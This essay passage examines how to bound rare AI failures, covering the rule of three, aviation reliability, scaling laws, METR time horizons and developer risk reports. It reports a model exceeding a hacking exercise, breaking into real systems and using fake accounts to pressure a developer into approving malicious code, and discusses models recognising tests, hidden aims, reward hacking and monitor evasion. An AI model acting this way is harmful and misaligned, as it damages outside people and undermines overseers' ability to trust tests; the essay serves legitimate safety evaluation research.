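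A common fault can be exposed in far fewer trials. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the model using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The model went beyond the exercise in 21% of runs, and the true rate under those conditions is probably between 10% and 36%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to decide against leaving the model unsupervised on such a task.

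The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million would be a misleading failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no route to the internet and so could not have failed in this way.

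If testers catch a fraction c of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(c × n). If they catch one failure in four, 3,000 clean trials give the same bound as 750 trials with perfect detection, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aerospace engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At one in a billion over ten hours, a single copy running continuously would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 such copies, the average wait for a failure would still be about 114 years.

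Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways to avoid an impossible amount of testing. The first is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate. This still takes far too much testing, partly because the last bugs cause failures so rarely. Edward Adams of IBM had found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in some large programs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The second is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority output. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, which nobody can establish at such low failure rates without just as much testing. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program in the 1980s, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, because they had shared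 causes of failure, as the reactor pumps did.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by working out what someone should believe after a test with no failures. An engineer who starts with no idea of the failure rate λ treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the weight she gives each value is proportional to e^(−λt). For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is also e^(−λt), and averaging it over her beliefs gives exactly one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, she should therefore give the system only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. To be confident about a billion hours, she would need either more than a billion hours of testing or other strong grounds for confidence.

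Regulators approved such software anyway. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* cites a British regulator's admission that it could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, the first airliner to rely on digital flight controls.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to do this. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not supply this evidence before the cars went on sale.

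Waymo, Google's sister company, collected its evidence by running a driverless taxi service, at first only in a few Phoenix suburbs with new roads and sunny weather. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, one would expect roughly 200 injuries over that distance, so luck can't explain an 82% reduction. But one would expect only about three deaths, which is too few to judge with much confidence whether Waymo's cars kill less often. Waymo also changed its software during those years, so the record combines results from different versions of the system.

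### How aviation gets round the limit

Airliners seem to achieve failure rates so low that no test could demonstrate them. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that the tests and calculations regulators require contribute less to our knowledge of this than the official account suggests. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for decades. Investigators study each serious failure in detail, and engineers use what they learn in the next design. Much of a new airliner's design has therefore already worked reliably on older ones, and a forecast of its safety rests largely on their record and on the claim that the new aircraft is much the same.

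A service record can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and died. Engineers had expected the structure to contain any such tear. Downer argues that they had reasoned well from what they knew, and that no reasonable programme of tests would have corrected them. The accident exposed their error, and the industry changed how it maintains ageing aircraft.

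A small change can also mean that a design's safety record no longer applies to it. The 737 had been flying for about 50 years when Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

AI meets one of Downer's conditions very well. A product used a billion times a day reaches three billion uses in three days, and no airliner has ever accumulated experience that fast. Developers can soon have excellent figures on common, visible failures, such as wrong answers to arithmetic questions.

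The other conditions fit AI badly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, by the start of September. The two probably share much of their training data and method, but nobody can identify which parts of the new model are unchanged, as an engineer can with a wing. AI failures are also easier to overlook than plane crashes. The incident that Anthropic's first search missed happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. Aviation also learned from accidents that killed at most a few hundred people each, but society couldn't learn this way from a disaster it didn't recover from.

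Some users could choose to meet Downer's conditions. A hospital could keep one model for ten years, investigate every failure and ignore each new release. The model might then deserve, for that hospital's purposes, the kind of trust people place in an old airliner. But the hospital would learn little about the newest models, which are the ones governments worry about.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

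The rule of three counts each trial only as a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same number of questions. A model's answers have some randomness, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if asked again. The paper therefore measures how probable the harmful answer is for each question, and calls this the question's *elicitation probability*. Testers can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

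Most of the risk comes from a few especially effective questions, and the more questions people ask, the more effective the best of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If p is the elicitation probability of the most effective question in a typical set of n, then −log p shrinks as a power of n. These invented numbers follow such a pattern:

| Questions in the set | Elicitation probability of the most effective one |
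|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

If the riskiest question in a set has a one-in-N chance of drawing a harmful answer, the number of zeros in N halves each time the set grows tenfold. A developer who put each of the 1,000 test questions to this model once would have only about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful answer, but users who then asked 100,000 such questions would get five or six. Jones and colleagues' method gives warning of this by fitting a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, on a suitable scale, and extending it to larger sets.

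Researchers tried the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their two base models, using questions that asked how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From between 100 and 1,000 questions, they forecast how likely the most effective question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to obtain the instructions. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. With 900 questions and a target of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, though often not by much, and these would have given a developer false comfort. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

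That is a real advance on counting failures, but it rests on strong assumptions. The test questions have to come from the same source as the real ones. The attackers in the experiment didn't adapt, whereas a determined person who is refused will try something cleverer. The ten most effective questions in a small set may also not include a rare kind that works much better.

The method also assumes that the model doesn't change. A successor has its own elicitation probabilities, so testers would have to measure them and fit a new line. Forecasting an unbuilt model's failures this way would require knowing how the line changes from one model to the next. Jones and colleagues studied four models but did not use one to predict another.

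### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, might weaken the results of the alignment tests.

The damage this does is easy to calculate in the worst case, where a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, only the remaining 1 − r count as trials, and the rule of three becomes 3/(n × (1 − r)). With 10,000 clean tests, the bound on how often it misbehaves outside tests is:

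| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | About 26% |
| All | No bound at all |

(In the fourth row only ten tests count, so the exact formula replaces the approximation.)

Nobody knows r for any current model. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a developer's description of a new model and its tests) reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated alignment tests. This is only a lower limit on r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An r of 13% would barely matter, but the true value could be higher.

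Researchers can sometimes measure directly how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In the same system card, Anthropic described finding and suppressing the patterns inside the model that went with thoughts of being tested. Misbehaviour then rose in some cases, though it stayed at or below the level of earlier models. So recognising the tests explained part of the model's good behaviour in them, but apparently not all of it.

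The incident with Mythos 5 has led to a dispute of this kind. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Better training would be a reason to expect good behaviour in real use, and perhaps from the next model too. If the newer models behaved better only because they recognised the test, the improvement would be no reason to expect either. More tests of the same kind can't settle the dispute, because the models would do well under either explanation.

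Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise may attack it more readily. Testers therefore can't just assume that their results are too favourable and add a safety margin. They have to find out which situations the model treats as tests and how that changes its behaviour.

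### From one model to the next

Developers already use their experience with old models in arguments about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have hidden, severe misalignment that shows up across most situations. A misaligned model has aims its developers didn't intend. One of the report's four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. The others concern experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

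Earlier models have had an enormous number of conversations, but each model is only one trial of whether a new model turns out to have hidden misalignment. If ten models in a row had been free of it, the exact version of the rule of three would put an upper bound of 26% on the probability that the eleventh has it. This bound assumes that somebody would have noticed misalignment in the first ten, and that the eleventh comes from the same population, although a new model is usually more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities or behaviour with scale among the limitations of its argument.

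The four claims support one another less than they seem to. A model that was good at hiding its aims could pass the alignment tests and look harmless in everyday use, so two of the claims could fail at once.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

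It matters a great deal for the next model which of these reasons supports the conclusion. A rough formula separates them:

chance of disaster = chance the model attempts it × chance safeguards don't stop it × chance it has the skill to succeed

If a model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the skill, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the model is certain to try and the safeguards are useless, so no evidence about its aims is needed. If its successor has a one in two chance of having the skill and nothing else changes, the successor may still be perfectly safe, but the same argument only limits the risk to 50%. Showing that the risk is still at most 1 in 10,000 would require evidence that the chance of the successor trying, multiplied by the chance of the safeguards failing, is at most 1 in 5,000.

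This support has already weakened. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". It also argued that this would hold for future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Stating the scope is good practice because readers can then see when the forecast no longer applies. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

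Testers are also finding it harder to determine the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out research projects of several weeks, partly because it seemed to follow the trend of earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on such trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving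 rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited may therefore stop holding before anyone can show that it has.

The other two factors might carry over to a successor, but someone would have to show that they do.

| What keeps the risk low | Why it might hold for a more capable model | What someone would have to show |
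|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | It wouldn't | A fresh upper limit on what each new model can do |
| The model's aims | Greater skill doesn't in itself bring worse aims | That tests can find bad aims, and that the same training gives larger models the same aims |
| Safeguards | Some work however skilled the model is | That they hold against an opponent more capable than today's model |

Researchers can check whether tests find bad aims in AI models by training models to have such aims. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave four teams of investigators a model trained to have a hidden aim. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Even if investigators found the aim in 20 models out of 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Aims that arise by accident may also be harder to find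 than planted ones.

Showing that aims survive an increase in capability requires a different experiment. A developer could train several models of increasing size by the same method and use the smaller ones to predict how often the largest will misbehave in a new set of tests. It would publish the prediction before running the tests. After several rounds, outsiders could judge how well aims carry over, at least across increases of that size. The result would stop applying if the developer changed the training method, which companies often do.

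The obvious way to test safeguards is to let a stronger model attack those built for a weaker one. A monitor that catches 99% of today's sabotage attempts might catch far fewer of a successor's. Testers can partly make up for not having the successor by giving the present model advantages, such as a full description of how the monitor works. Limits on what a model can reach, such as running it on a computer with no outside connection, should work better than monitors against a successor. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that even the company's present monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

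## Extending measured trends

Tests of one AI model are weak evidence about its successor, but measurements of a long series of models may show a trend that the successor will continue. Before training a model, developers can often predict how well it will guess the next word of a text. They find it harder to predict the length of the tasks it will be able to complete, and much harder to predict whether it will do any damage.

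### Scaling laws

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its score is called the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text. If a model gave every correct token a 25% chance, its loss would be 1.39. Raising that chance to 50% would lower the loss to 0.69.

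In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls very regularly as developers use more computation, more data or larger models. The relationship is a power law, which researchers often write with a floor added:

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. The constant a sets the scale, b determines how quickly the loss falls as C grows, and c is the loss that would remain however large C became, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers fit a, b and c to the losses of small models and then calculate L for a large one.

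Suppose c is 1, a is 1 and b is 0.15. The loss is 2 with one unit of computation, 1.5 with a hundred units and 1.25 with ten thousand. Each hundredfold increase in computation brings half the improvement of the one before.

OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of in-house code. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made an accurate prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. It also predicted scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

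Sceptics about safety forecasts ask for a record of numerical predictions that were made before a system was finished and could have turned out wrong. OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 are such a record, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word for when it made them. The GPT-4 technical report also contains a failure of extrapolation. On a test called "hindsight neglect", which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly everything right.

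Later research found that scores on particular tasks often don't follow a simple law. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined data on 46 tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of them. On the others, scores were noisy, stayed flat, got worse or suddenly jumped.

Some jumps in measured ability come from the way testers score the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get 11% of the answers right. At 90% per token it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because anyone who needs the whole answer to be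 right will also experience the jump.

### METR's task-length measure

METR's 50% time horizon, which the first section introduced, measures ability in a more familiar unit. METR paid people to do a set of mostly software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. The blog emptysqua.re explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. METR then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as:

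chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people take to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. On the same curve, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less, so a four-hour horizon does not mean the model can reliably do half a day's work.

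METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The doubling time then seemed to shrink. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its task set, the more recent models showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

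In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure again, using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over two years, because growth is 2 raised to the power of (months ÷ doubling time):

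| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | A horizon of one working week becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 11 weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 102 weeks |

An error in today's horizon distorts the forecast less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, this would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each variation of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

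Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may also not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024, when the best models' horizons were mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, but it can't explain the fast growth since then.

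METR's time-horizon measure is getting less precise as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the task set took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The new set has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates.

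Critics also doubt that the measure reflects ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap could come from his method, which converts scores on another index into task lengths. But METR's own *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

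### Trends that broke in 2026

A scaling law relates loss to computation, so forecasting loss for a given date also requires guessing how much computation developers will use. If they increase it by the same factor every year and keep the same methods, the yearly improvement in loss should gradually shrink.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of loss for 13 models, all measured on the same in-house code, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed it for METR. OpenAI's loss did the opposite, falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The probability that a model gives to the correct token (again a geometric mean) therefore rose by about 17% a year after that date, up from about 2% a year before it.

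The break is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI concedes that its test text is small.

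Forecasters need to know why the trend broke. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster progress should end once the company has caught up. Techkoll's account of Anthropic's figures fits this explanation, since Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and the fall has sped up less clearly. Pachocki, however, thinks that AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. A forecaster who averaged the two explanations equally would predict a yearly fall in loss of about 0.09, which neither explanation implies.

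Other measures also ran ahead of their earlier trends. Cotra calculated in early 2026 that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, was 153 in November 2025. Estimates of its trend growth range from about 14 to 17 points a year.

| Quantity | What the earlier trend implied | What happened |
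|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | A fall of 0.022 a year | A fall of 0.156 a year from February 2026 |
| Longest 50% time horizon | Just under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 to 170 by November 2026 | 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 |

The index result, from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, is the weakest evidence of the three. It shows progress only three to six months ahead of trend, and Epoch's scores can change. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in one Epoch analysis and 169 in the newsletter.

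The choice of starting date affected time-horizon forecasts more than the choice of method. The best model in November 2025 had a time horizon of about five hours. A seven-month doubling time would have given about 16 hours a year later, and a 3.5-month doubling time about 54. METR's new figure of roughly 40 hours is closer to the faster projection, although the tasks have changed. Forecasters had both rates at the time but no sure way to choose between them.

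An even more cautious projection, from METR, put the worst case for OpenAI's models at a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came close two months earlier, at about 12 hours. METR had made no forecast about Anthropic, but a government worried about dangerous AI in general would have wanted one that covered every developer.

The causes of these breaks are hard to separate even in hindsight. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale *reinforcement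 learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. If so, each company would get this speed-up only once, whereas a speed-up caused by AI research assistants could happen again.

### From loss to harm

Basing a safety forecast on a scaling law requires three inferences: from loss to ability, from ability to possible harm, and from possible harm to actual harm. Even a very accurate forecast of loss provides no evidence for these inferences.

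The link between loss and ability can be loose, as OpenAI's models show. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Then in 2026 loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching break in trend, according to Techkoll. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of written reasoning, which loss doesn't measure.

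Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among 19 open-weight models, capability at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. Someone who knew the next model's loss exactly, but assumed that equal loss meant equal ability, would have missed about half of a year's progress. Loss also doesn't identify which abilities a model will have. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

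The link between loss and capability could weaken further if governments or companies relied on it. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on loss as a shared measure and to adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper made loss famous, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A company facing a limit on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and its models would then be more capable than one would predict from their loss.

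Predicting possible harm from measured abilities requires knowing which abilities the harm depends on. A single index can hide differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone worried about hacking would care more about the software engineering score.

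The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work also matters more for some harms than for others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation. METR likewise found that none of the evaluations AI designed for its researchers was good enough to use. Such work calls for judgement and can't be checked automatically, whereas a hacker or an AI agent can tell at once whether a break-in has worked. For harms that involve checkable tasks, METR's horizon may therefore be a better guide than the office data Naam cites.

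The number of attempts also matters. If an attack succeeds only 10% of the time but is easy to repeat, 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The same model would be of little use to an attacker with only one chance. A 50% horizon can therefore understate the danger of attacks that are easy to repeat and overstate the danger of those that allow only one attempt.

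Whether possible harm becomes actual harm depends on who wants to cause it, what safeguards are in place and, for loss of control, what the model itself tends to do. Scaling laws do not predict any of these factors. Suppose a forecaster knows the next model's loss exactly. She thinks there is a 5% to 50% chance that the model will have some dangerous ability and, if it does, a 1% to 30% chance of a disaster. Her estimate of the risk still ranges from 0.05% to 15%, a 300-fold difference.

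### Has anyone found a trend in safety?

Measuring a trend in some safety property directly would avoid most of these steps. A few researchers have done this, but nobody appears to have published a law that predicted how safely a later commercial model would behave.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 was slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining, and much better after further training on human feedback. The earlier trend applied to models made in one way, and developers had since changed their methods.

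In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a regular pattern in a property that matters for safety. They trained language models to score well on an imperfect reward model, and used a larger model's scores to stand in for what people really wanted. As training went on, the score from the larger model rose and then fell, because the language models learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The curve followed a simple formula whose constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. But the experiment was small and artificial. To use it for a safety forecast, someone would have to predict how often a future product exploits flaws in its training and then check the result.

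Even a correct forecast could mislead if it covered only behaviour in tests. Suppose three successive models misbehave in 8%, 4% and 2% of tests, and a forecaster correctly predicts 1% for the fourth. All four models might misbehave 8% of the time when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. They would produce these same results if they recognised none, 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the tests, respectively. The forecast would then be correct even though behaviour in real use hadn't improved.

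METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because a test environment looks fake. This gives some reason to worry about extending trends in alignment test results. Developers could instead track misbehaviour in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. They would then have to show that their monitors catch a steady share of it, because a falling count could also mean that newer models are better at avoiding detection.

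## Expert judgement and scored forecasts

No formula turns an AI model's test scores into a probability of disaster, so governments that want a number usually have to ask specialists. A specialist who answers "3%" may have weighed trends, tests and theory, but nobody else can see how she weighed them. Her answer is good evidence only if her experience has made her good at estimating such probabilities.

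### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was often right. They had expected to disagree about experts, but they agreed on these conditions.

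Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet them however long they practise, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of intuition she has, because it often depends on how consistent her information is rather than how good it is. Feedback can mislead her too. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had intuitions that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and seemed to prove him right. An AI developer could make a similar but milder mistake. If it is sure that a model is safe and therefore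 monitors it lightly, it will find few failures and become more confident.

Political experts have done badly on long-range questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed respected analysts disagreeing about the most basic questions of the cold war. Tetlock then collected experts' long-term forecasts and reported in 2005 that, on political events, they were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the subject more than the experts. The twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. Tetlock's later "superforecasters" earned their reputation on shorter-range questions, where they soon learned whether they were right.

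Experts also tend to judge some questions in their field better than others. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors may judge unpaid bills well but miss signs of fraud. A researcher who trains AI models gets constant feedback about what makes training work, but none about whether people would keep control of a system far more capable than they are, because nobody has seen such a system. She may still know facts and arguments that bear on the question, and these deserve attention, but she has had no practice at judging whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

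### The extinction tournament

The most careful attempt to get such numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants answered questions over four stages, worked in teams and argued with one another. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers offered cash prizes for accuracy and hoped that the two groups would converge on good predictions.

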